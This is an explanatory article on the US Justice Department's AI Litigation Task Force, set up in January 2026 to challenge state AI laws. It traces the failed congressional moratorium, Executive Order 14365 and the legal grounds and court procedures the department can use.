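# The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and its challenges to state AI laws

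## How federal power can be used against a state AI law

The AI Litigation Task Force was a unit of the US Justice Department whose only job was to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence that the Trump administration considered too burdensome. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up by memo on January 9, 2026, under an order President Trump had signed the month before. According to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026, which is to absorb the older unit. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official name for AI of any ability.

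### Why most of the rules come from states

Congress has never passed a comprehensive law on AI, though it has legislated on narrow points. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Otherwise, federal officials mostly apply older statutes on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights, which Congress wrote without AI in mind. On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department again relied on existing law in guidance to companies on their use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" and said its guidance "creates no new legal obligations".

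The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, while the states keep a general authority to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. A state legislature can therefore regulate AI in hiring, lending or medicine unless federal law prevents it. Colorado lawmakers used this authority in 2024 to address algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system unlawfully treats or affects protected groups differently. California and New York have since written rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models.

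A company that sells one product nationwide may have to satisfy all of these laws at once. This is the administration's main complaint, and the founding memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats Trump's phrase about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Even so, state legislators had introduced more AI bills by mid-June 2026 than in the year before, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026).

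### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell the attorney general which kinds of case to bring, have a department study a question, or direct agencies to attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them room. Trump's December 2025 order did all three. It directed the attorney general to form the task force and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program.

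A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not a president's policy. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum did not displace Texas's rules of criminal procedure.

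An executive order can carry the force of law where Congress has delegated the power behind it, but Congress has passed no statute giving the president authority over state AI laws. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes the December 2025 order, has argued since the week it was signed that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI. Over the following year, according to Broadband Breakfast, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were the order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

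Companies still have to comply with a state AI law after the president signs an order against it. They no longer have to if the state's legislature repeals the law, if Congress (or an agency using power that Congress gave it) overrides it, or if a court forbids state officials to enforce it. Bondi's task force existed to seek such court orders.

### How the Justice Department gets into court

The most direct course is for the United States to sue the state, or the officials who enforce the law, in federal court. States are normally immune from suit in federal court without their consent, but not when the United States is the plaintiff. The best-known modern example is *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the Justice Department sued over an Arizona immigration law and the Supreme Court found three of the four disputed provisions invalid.

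Suing gives the department the most control, since it chooses the law, the claims, the court and the timing, and doesn't have to wait for a company to complain. But suing also places the most obligations on the department, whose lawyers must show that the state law concretely injures the United States, carry the burden of proof, hand over evidence if the judge allows discovery, and staff the case through any appeal. If they lose on appeal, the precedent counts against the federal government in later cases.

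The Justice Department has been building capacity for this kind of work. *DOJ's New Affirmative Litigation Branch* (Schwei, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a new Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch that would expand the department's ability to sue corporations and state actors. The department already sues states, and its *Select Publications* page lists *U.S. v. New Jersey* from February 2026 and *U.S. v. Virginia* from June.

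Intervention means joining a lawsuit that someone else has started, as a party with claims of one's own. Under the federal rules of procedure, an outsider can sometimes intervene as of right, for example when a federal statute grants it that right, and can otherwise ask the judge for permission. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene when a plaintiff alleges a denial of equal protection on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The United States can then win the same relief as if it had brought the suit.

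When the Justice Department intervenes in a company's suit against a state AI law, it takes on most of a plaintiff's burdens. It must plead and prove its claims, follow the court's schedule and is bound by the judgment, but it can also ask for an injunction and appeal if it loses. It gives up the choice of case, because the company has already selected the state, the court and the timing, and has framed the dispute around its own business. If the company later settles or withdraws, the department can continue alone only if it has a sufficient stake of its own. The department intervened in such a suit in Colorado in April 2026, brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

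A statement of interest commits the department to much less. Federal law lets the attorney general send any Justice Department officer to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a case pending in a federal or state court, usually by filing a brief that gives the government's view. The department does not become a party, so it brings no claims, faces no discovery, cannot appeal, and is not bound by the result. The judge can reject its argument. The main risk is to the government's reputation, because its legal position is on record and opponents can quote it later.

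In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The law bans nudification technology, which uses AI to alter a picture of a real person to make them appear nude. A federal judge was considering whether to block the ban when the department filed the brief, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

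The department had all of these options long before January 2026, and its lawyers can use them without involving the task force. A Justice Department filing against a state AI law is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the task force was responsible for it.

### The legal grounds, defined

In her memo, Bondi told the task force to challenge state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that "are preempted by existing Federal regulations", or that are "otherwise unlawful". The last phrase is broad enough to cover the rest of the Constitution, including its guarantees of equal protection and free speech.

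**Preemption** is the rule, drawn from the Supremacy Clause, that valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or enters a field it reserves. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by stating in a statute which ones it overrides. Courts can also find implied preemption when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones, when a person could not obey both sets of rules, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

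Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, is an example of express preemption. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed "floor preemption" instead, Broadband Breakfast reports. A federal floor overrides state laws that are less protective than the federal one and lets more protective laws stay in force, while a federal ceiling would override the stricter state laws.

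**The dormant Commerce Clause** is a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It is called "dormant" because it applies even where Congress has not acted. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state business almost always fails, while one that treats local and outside firms alike fails only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

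**Equal protection** comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". Nearly every law treats some people differently, and courts usually accept this if the distinction is rationally related to a legitimate aim. They apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to laws that classify people by race or national origin, and an intermediate test to laws that classify people by sex.

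**The First Amendment** bars both state and federal governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts presume that a rule is unconstitutional if it is content-based, meaning that it singles out speech for its subject or message. A compelled speech rule makes a person or company say something it otherwise would not. Courts often treat these rules with the same suspicion, but they are more lenient when a business only has to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

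**Strict scrutiny** is the most demanding test courts apply to a law. The state has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In speech cases, narrow tailoring means that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Few laws pass, so lawyers often argue hardest over whether the test applies.

### The preliminary injunction

Constitutional cases can take years. A challenger who does not want to live under the law in the meantime can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law or act while a lawsuit is being decided. The Supreme Court gave the standard test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales. The party asking for the order must show that:

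1. it is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the underlying legal claims;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, of a kind that a later award of money could not put right;
3. the balance of equities, which is to say the hardship to each side, tips in its favor;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

When a government defends its own law, judges commonly treat the third and fourth factors as one because they reason that the government's interest is the public's. In free speech cases, the first factor usually decides the outcome because the Supreme Court regards even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm. The federal appeals court that covers Minnesota words the test somewhat differently and requires a stronger showing on the merits from someone seeking to halt a state statute than from someone challenging, say, a private contract.

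Only a party to a lawsuit can obtain an injunction against enforcing a state law. The Justice Department can request one in its own suit or as an intervenor, but in a statement of interest it can only support another party's request. The injunction's scope also depends on who obtains it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges likely lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs before them. If a single company wins, a judge may bar the state from enforcing its law against that company while everyone else remains subject to it. Complete relief for the United States could plausibly mean stopping enforcement altogether.

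Either side can immediately appeal a judge's decision to grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. The decision is not a final ruling on the law. A judge who grants the injunction has found only that the challenger will probably win, and one who refuses it may still strike down the law after hearing the full case.

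## From the failed moratorium to the December 2025 executive order

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws by statute, which would have made most lawsuits against individual states unnecessary. The Senate removed the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill in July. The second, a provision meant for the annual defense bill, failed on December 2. Nine days later, Trump signed the order that created the task force.

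### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was one clause in the long bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. (IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives approved would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time. The text defined "automated decision system" as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. This definition would arguably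 cover an ordinary credit score.

The moratorium had two exceptions. The first, which House Republicans added shortly before the vote, let states keep enforcing any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The second let them enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt, if those laws met all three conditions. A law's primary purpose and effect had to be removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures for it. It could place no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law did so or a general law treated comparable software the same way. Any fee it imposed had to be reasonable. An ordinary consumer-protection statute might treat AI like any other software, but its main purpose is not to speed up AI's adoption, so the second exception would not clearly have covered it.

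Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists the laws she expected it to block, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the right of consumers in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling. It also lists laws that let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, since the exception for criminal penalties would not have protected civil suits. She was less sure about laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices, and wrote only that they could be preempted.

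### How the Senate removed it

Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions in these bills that have little to do with the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

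Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tried to satisfy the rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 version would have added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund for extending internet access (Roll Call, *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025). Only states that paused their AI rules could have received a share. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the bill text called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

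BEAD was worth $42 billion in total, and it was unclear how much of that a state would risk by regulating AI. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that the administration could use Cruz's text to rescind a state's existing grants and restore them only if the state agreed to the pause. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the text and then reopened her review within days. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that she would allow the provision if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

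By then the opposition included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, a post by lawyers at the firm Covington. In early June, state lawmakers released a letter signed by 260 Republicans and 259 Democrats.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed on a weaker, five-year version that exempted certain state laws, but she abandoned the deal during an all-night session of votes on amendments. Early on July 1, she offered an amendment with Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, Insurance Journal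 (2025) reported.

The tally probably overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Since Tillis cast the only opposing vote, Cruz must have voted to strike his own provision. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also objected to the provision's design because it put popular internet grants at risk.

The result was still a defeat for the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who had backed the moratorium. The moratorium had also been the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump had made no direct public statement about it, as IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* later noted. On July 4, he signed the bill without the moratorium.

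### The AI Action Plan and the defense bill

On July 23, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), kept Cruz's idea of using federal money as leverage. It recommended that agencies with AI-related discretionary funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work. Neither recommendation involved the Justice Department or a lawsuit. In a concession to the states, the plan also stated that the federal government should not interfere with their right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

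Cruz promised to reintroduce the moratorium and included it in a legislative framework he released in September, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

In November, Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the next serious push for preemption, trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. They hoped to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

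This time Trump campaigned in public, posting on Truth Social on November 18 that state overregulation threatened the growth that AI investment was bringing. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA*, 2025).

It is hard to say what the defense-bill provision would have done. Scalise had released neither a text nor an outline of the provision's scope or length when his effort became public, and neither chamber had included preemption in the version of the bill it passed. MacKenzie reports both points in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the effort.

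On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, but that Republicans were "still looking at other places". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated this as a sign that the companies and Sacks had failed to persuade lawmakers.

### The leaked draft

The White House already had an alternative in a draft executive order, six pages long and dated November 19. Its title was "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft reached several news outlets the day after Trump's post, and the newsletter Transformer published it in full. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that Trump might sign it as early as November 21.

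The White House was reportedly holding back the draft executive order while Congress debated the defense bill, according to *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Decoder's *Trump drafts executive order to block states from passing their own* cites Punchbowl News for the same account and calls the draft a "Plan B". Officials would not confirm any of this at the time, and a White House spokesperson told Politico that talk of potential orders was "speculation", according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025).

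The draft order already included the litigation task force and the legal grounds that Bondi later copied into her memo. The first ground was that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In September, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the dormant Commerce Clause limits state AI laws. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* pointed out the close resemblance. This does not establish that the firm influenced the drafting, since the doctrine is old and any lawyer challenging a state's business regulation would consider it.

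### The December order and its deadlines

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Six of its nine sections assign work to officials. The calendar dates below are counted from the signing date.

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days: January 10, 2026 |
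| 4 | Commerce secretary | Publish a review of state AI laws | 90 days: March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce secretary | Set conditions on leftover broadband money | 90 days: March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Assess whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None |
| 6 | FCC chair | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes the laws it has identified |
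| 7 | Federal Trade Commission chair | Issue a policy statement on AI and deception | 90 days: March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Prepare a legislative recommendation | None |

**Purpose and policy (sections 1 and 2).** In section 1, Trump makes three complaints about state laws: a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some states require companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He calls for a national standard, to be made with Congress, and presents the rest of the order as a way to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until one exists.

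Colorado's law is the only state AI law that Trump singles out in the order, as an example of ideological bias. He writes that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might make models "produce false results" so that protected groups are not treated or affected differently. His argument seems to be that an accurate model will sometimes produce different results for different groups, so requiring developers to remove the difference makes the model less accurate. He gives no example of this. In Cantwell's summary, the law requires developers and deployers to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

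The November draft also attacked a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" in California, which it said rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and it blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". (The quotations are from *Rumored Trump EO*, a machine transcription of the leaked document.) The signed order omits both passages, but this gave California little protection because its sections 4 and 6 both deal with state disclosure rules.

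Section 2, a single sentence, makes it federal policy to sustain and enhance US dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order does not define "minimally burdensome", although several later sections require officials to measure state laws against that phrase.

Section 3 of the order requires the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2. This is slightly narrower than the draft, which covered "State AI laws" without that limit. The policy helps the department choose which laws to challenge but is not itself a ground for a lawsuit.

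The task force must consult four White House officials "from time to time" about which laws warrant a challenge: the special advisor for AI and crypto (then Sacks), the president's assistants for science and for economic policy, and the White House counsel. It can challenge laws on the Commerce Department's list "if appropriate", but does not have to wait for the list.

Section 4 requires the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. The review must at least cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Trump's complaint about Colorado fits the first category, and California's disclosure law is an obvious candidate for the second. The final order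 also lets the secretary name state laws that promote innovation, which the draft did not.

**Funding conditions (section 5).** Congress had refused in July to tie $500 million in broadband money to state AI laws. Trump's order set conditions on a much larger sum from the same program, BEAD. The money comes from BEAD's "non-deployment funds", which are what remains after states have paid for building networks. The administration's cost-cutting had left about $21 billion of these funds across all states and territories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. States whose laws the Commerce Department identifies as onerous are to be ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order does not specify how far federal law allows this.

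Section 5(b) extends the idea to other discretionary grants, for which an agency has some choice over recipients and terms. Agencies must determine whether they may require a state, as a condition of funding, not to enact a conflicting AI law. A state that already has one could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the grant.

The conflicting laws expressly include any that the task force has challenged under section 3. A lawsuit could therefore cost a state money before any judge ruled on it, if an agency decided it had the power to impose the condition. That would give the task force some leverage even in cases it might lose.

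Section 6 requires the FCC's chair to open a proceeding on whether to set a national standard for what companies report and disclose about their AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The FCC does not have to adopt a standard. This is the only deadline that depends on another agency's work, because the FCC's 90 days begin when the Commerce Department publishes its list. If Commerce had published the list on March 11, the FCC would have had until June 9.

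The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Trump told its chair to explain "the circumstances" in which that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful outputs, wording that assumes such circumstances exist. The theory is that a company obeying such a state law would be giving its customers false answers, so it could not comply with both laws.

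### What the exemptions cover

In section 8, Trump returns to Congress. He tells the special advisor for AI and crypto and his science assistant to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. Section 8(b) then lists subjects on which the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws":

- child safety protections;
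- AI computing and data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms";
- a state government's own procurement and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined", though the order does not specify who determines them.

The draft had no such list. The opening words of section 8(b) limit the list to the "legislative recommendation called for in subsection (a)", though some summaries misread it as a general exemption for child-safety laws. The sections on the task force, the Commerce review and grant conditions contain no similar exemption. Trump writes in section 1 that children should be protected, but there too he is describing the future national framework.

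The Justice Department could therefore sue over a state's child-safety law without breaching the order, provided it considered the law inconsistent with the section 2 policy and had a legal ground for the suit. The Commerce Department could also list such a law as onerous, which would put the state's leftover broadband money at risk. Section 8 itself covers only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so the two advisers could still propose overriding a child-safety law that they believe is already unconstitutional. The order does not limit what Congress can put in a bill.

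A state could not enforce the exemptions in court, because Section 9 provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Section 9 also requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and subject to available funding. Most executive orders include these clauses.

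## The January 2026 memo and how the task force was set up

The December 2025 order gave Attorney General Pam Bondi until January 10, 2026, to create the task force. She created it a day early, in a memo of about one page to all Justice Department employees. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* described the memo as internal, but MLex's *Bondi stands up AI Litigation Task Force at US DOJ* (2026) attached a copy the day it was issued, and the Department of Justice now lists it among the attorney general's publications.

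The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. It also had the easiest job, because Bondi only had to sign a memo, while the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission had to produce a legal review, grant conditions and a policy statement by March 11.

### The mandate

Much of the memo is quotation. Bondi begins with Trump's statements about AI dominance and the "patchwork" of state rules, repeats the federal policy from section 2 of his order, and creates the task force in the words of section 3. All five footnotes cite the order. She cites no statute or court decision and names no state law, not even Colorado's, which Trump had singled out a month earlier.

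The task force's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the federal policy. Read literally, this kept it out of all other AI work, such as prosecuting people who use AI for fraud or defending a federal AI program in court. The phrase did not limit the department's other offices. The task force's successor has a much wider remit.

Bondi's three grounds for a challenge are interstate commerce, preemption by "existing Federal regulations", and a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful". The preemption ground is oddly narrow, because regulations are rules that agencies issue under statutes, and the phrase does not obviously cover preemption by a statute itself. *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, by the law firm BakerHostetler, paraphrases it as covering both. The difference has little practical effect, because a state law that a federal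 statute overrides would be "otherwise unlawful" anyway. The word "existing" matters more, because it means the task force could not rely on a federal disclosure standard that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had yet to adopt.

Bondi also made three small cuts to the order's wording, as a comparison with the text in the Federal Register (2025) shows:

- Trump introduced the grounds with the word "including", which made them examples. Bondi dropped the word, though "otherwise unlawful" leaves the list open in practice.
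- Trump wrote "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Bondi left out the reference to her judgment. She would still decide what to file, and a judge would still decide whether she was right.
- Trump mentioned the laws that the Commerce Department was to identify as possible targets. Bondi did not mention Commerce at all.

Neither the order nor the memo requires a referral from the Commerce Department before the task force can sue. Under the order, the task force did not have to wait for Commerce's list, and the memo contains no referral procedure. The law firm Baker Botts, in its analysis of the memo, makes the common mistake of treating a referral as a necessary first step.

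### Who belonged to it

Trump's order did not specify who should sit on the task force, so Bondi decided this in her memo. She made the attorney general or a designee the chair and the associate attorney general the vice chair. The other members would be representatives of four offices, plus any others she chose to add "from time to time". The memo lists only the offices, so the table adds the officials who led them that January.

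| Office represented | Head in January 2026 | Role in the department |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy Attorney General | Todd Blanche | Second in command; supervises every unit and stands in for the attorney general |
| Associate Attorney General | Stanley Woodward | Third in command; oversees the Civil, Civil Rights, Antitrust and Environment divisions |
| Solicitor General | D. John Sauer | Represents the government in the Supreme Court and controls its appeals |
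| Civil Division | Brett Shumate | Handles most of the government's civil lawsuits |

The vice chair's position was useful because the associate attorney general oversees both the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, and so has authority over many of the lawyers who might bring a case. Bondi did not name the Civil Rights Division as a member, which is a little surprising, since a claim that a state AI law denies people equal protection would fall within its field. She could have added it later without issuing a new memo.

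The Solicitor General's office decides whether the federal government will appeal a loss in a lower court. It also has to approve any federal intervention or friend-of-the-court brief in an appeals court, and it presents the government's case in the Supreme Court. If trial lawyers sued a state on a theory the office disliked and lost, the office could end the case by declining to appeal. The office also has to consider how an argument might affect other federal cases. For instance, a sweeping First Amendment attack on a state's AI disclosure law could later help a company challenge a federal disclosure rule. Including the office from the start made it more likely that someone would raise such problems before the department filed anything.

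The Civil Division supplies most of the trial lawyers for cases of this kind. It is the department's largest litigating unit, and Congress funded 1,385 positions there for fiscal 2026, including 1,063 for attorneys, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. The department's *Civil Division FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that about 78% of the division's caseload is defensive and that the division cannot control how many of those cases arrive.

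The lawyers best placed to sue a state work in the division's Affirmative Litigation Section, part of the new branch that Jenner & Block described in 2025. The section sues states, cities and private parties that "interfere with or obstruct federal policies". The branch has recently challenged, among other laws, state and local laws that impede immigration enforcement and a state's ban on natural gas. According to Schwei and colleagues, many lawyers who brought such suits previously also carried heavy defensive caseloads, while the new branch has attorneys who work only on these suits.

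Other parts of the division would also have had work. Its Appellate Staff argues cases in the federal appeals courts. Its Federal Programs Branch defends presidential policies, often against state attorneys general seeking emergency orders. That branch would probably have defended the executive order's grant conditions if a state had sued over them.

Baker Botts infers from the task force's membership that the department would treat challenges to state AI laws as matters of "institutional and constitutional significance". That is plausible, but the membership is weak evidence for it, because a federal suit against a state would normally involve the Civil Division and senior officials anyway. The Solicitor General's office would also have to approve any appeal.

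### The four White House advisers

Bondi copied the duty to consult four White House officials from the order, and the memo gives them by title only. In January 2026 they were:

- **Special Advisor for AI and Crypto:** David Sacks, a venture capitalist;
- **Assistant to the President for Science and Technology:** Michael Kratsios, who also directed the White House science office;
- **Assistant to the President for Economic Policy:** Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council;
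- **Assistant to the President and Counsel to the President:** David Warrington, the chief White House lawyer.

The advisers were to help choose which state laws to challenge, and three of the four held policy rather than legal posts. Sacks and Kratsios had also backed the general moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025, and they could now recommend individual laws for the department to challenge in court.

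On paper, the advisers had no vote or veto, and the task force had to consult them only "from time to time," with no set schedule. It did not have to consult the commerce secretary, or to warn a state before suing.

On March 26, Reuters reported that Sacks was stepping down after using up the 130 days of service allowed by his temporary status as a special government employee. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's outside council of science and technology advisers. The duty to consult was tied to his old post, so the task force no longer had to ask for his views, though it still could.

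### What the memo leaves out

Neither Bondi nor Trump defined a "State AI law", though the House's moratorium bill had attempted a definition. The memo left unclear whether the task force could challenge a general privacy statute with one clause on automated decisions, or an old consumer-protection law that a state had begun to apply to chatbots.

Bondi also gave no criteria for choosing among the laws that did qualify, such as their cost to companies, the number of people affected, or the department's chances of winning. At least 38 states had AI laws when she signed the memo, and it was not yet clear which of them the administration would consider burdensome, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The memo sets no timetable for a first case and no end date for the task force.

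Nor does it mention money or staff. Trump had made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the task force had to work within what Congress had already provided. The department's budget requests for fiscal 2027 give some idea of its priorities:

- **The Civil Division** asked for $477.6 million, about 15% more than in 2026. Its only program increase was $11.3 million and 45 positions for claims over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a military base in North Carolina. The Department of Justice document does not mention the task force, and AI appears in it only as a feature of document-review software.
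- **The department's leadership offices**, which include those of the task force's chair and vice chair, asked for 29 more positions. Of these, 20 would restore posts lost to earlier budget limits and nine would go to public affairs, according to the Department of Justice. That request does not mention the task force either.
- **The Civil Rights Division** asked for $1.4 million and 12 positions for a section on gun rights. The Department of Justice explained that this section would help carry out the strategies of the Second Amendment Enforcement Task Force, which the attorney general had created in April 2025.

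The comparison with the gun-rights task force is suggestive but not quite fair, because agencies start preparing their budgets many months ahead and that task force was nine months older. However, the Civil Division's recruitment supports the same conclusion. Fox News reported that the division offered lawyers signing bonuses of up to $25,000 for work on immigration lawsuits and investigations of transgender medical treatment. Bondi may simply have expected existing staff to handle the AI cases, which would require no new money.

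The memo requires no reports to the president, Congress or the public. The order also does not require the task force to publish anything, though it does tell the Commerce Department to publish its review of state laws.

As far as the public record shows, the department never released the names of the offices' representatives, the number of lawyers involved, or the date of any meeting. The department's page with the memo lists six later documents from February to June 2026, and none of their titles refers to the task force. The White House did not directly respond to questions about the task force in early March, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the department again gave no staff numbers or costs when it announced the successor body in November.

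Some of this secrecy is ordinary. Federal open-meeting rules for advisory committees do not apply to groups made up only of regular federal employees, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the department withhold its lawyers' case preparation and internal deliberations. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether the task force had lawyers working full time on state AI laws or was a committee whose members met occasionally and sent the work elsewhere. Bondi's description of a body "composed of representatives" of existing offices fits a committee better.

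### No new legal powers

Bondi could have sued a state without the task force. Federal statutes already put the government's litigation under the attorney general's direction, and section 9 of the order left every department's existing legal authority unchanged. The task force could not suspend a state law, fine a state, or excuse a company from complying. Its lawyers would have to meet the same requirements in court as other Justice Department lawyers.

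Baker Botts compares this with two earlier federal efforts to set uniform national rules. The Airline Deregulation Act barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. The Clean Air Act restricted their power to regulate emissions from new vehicles, unless the Environmental Protection Agency granted a waiver. The task force was pursuing the same kind of uniformity through lawsuits, without an equivalent statute displacing state AI laws.

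Companies therefore still had to comply with state AI laws after January 9. BakerHostetler told clients that the laws remained "fully enforceable" for the time being. It advised companies to identify AI systems that several states regulate and to check whether their supplier contracts could adapt if the rules changed.

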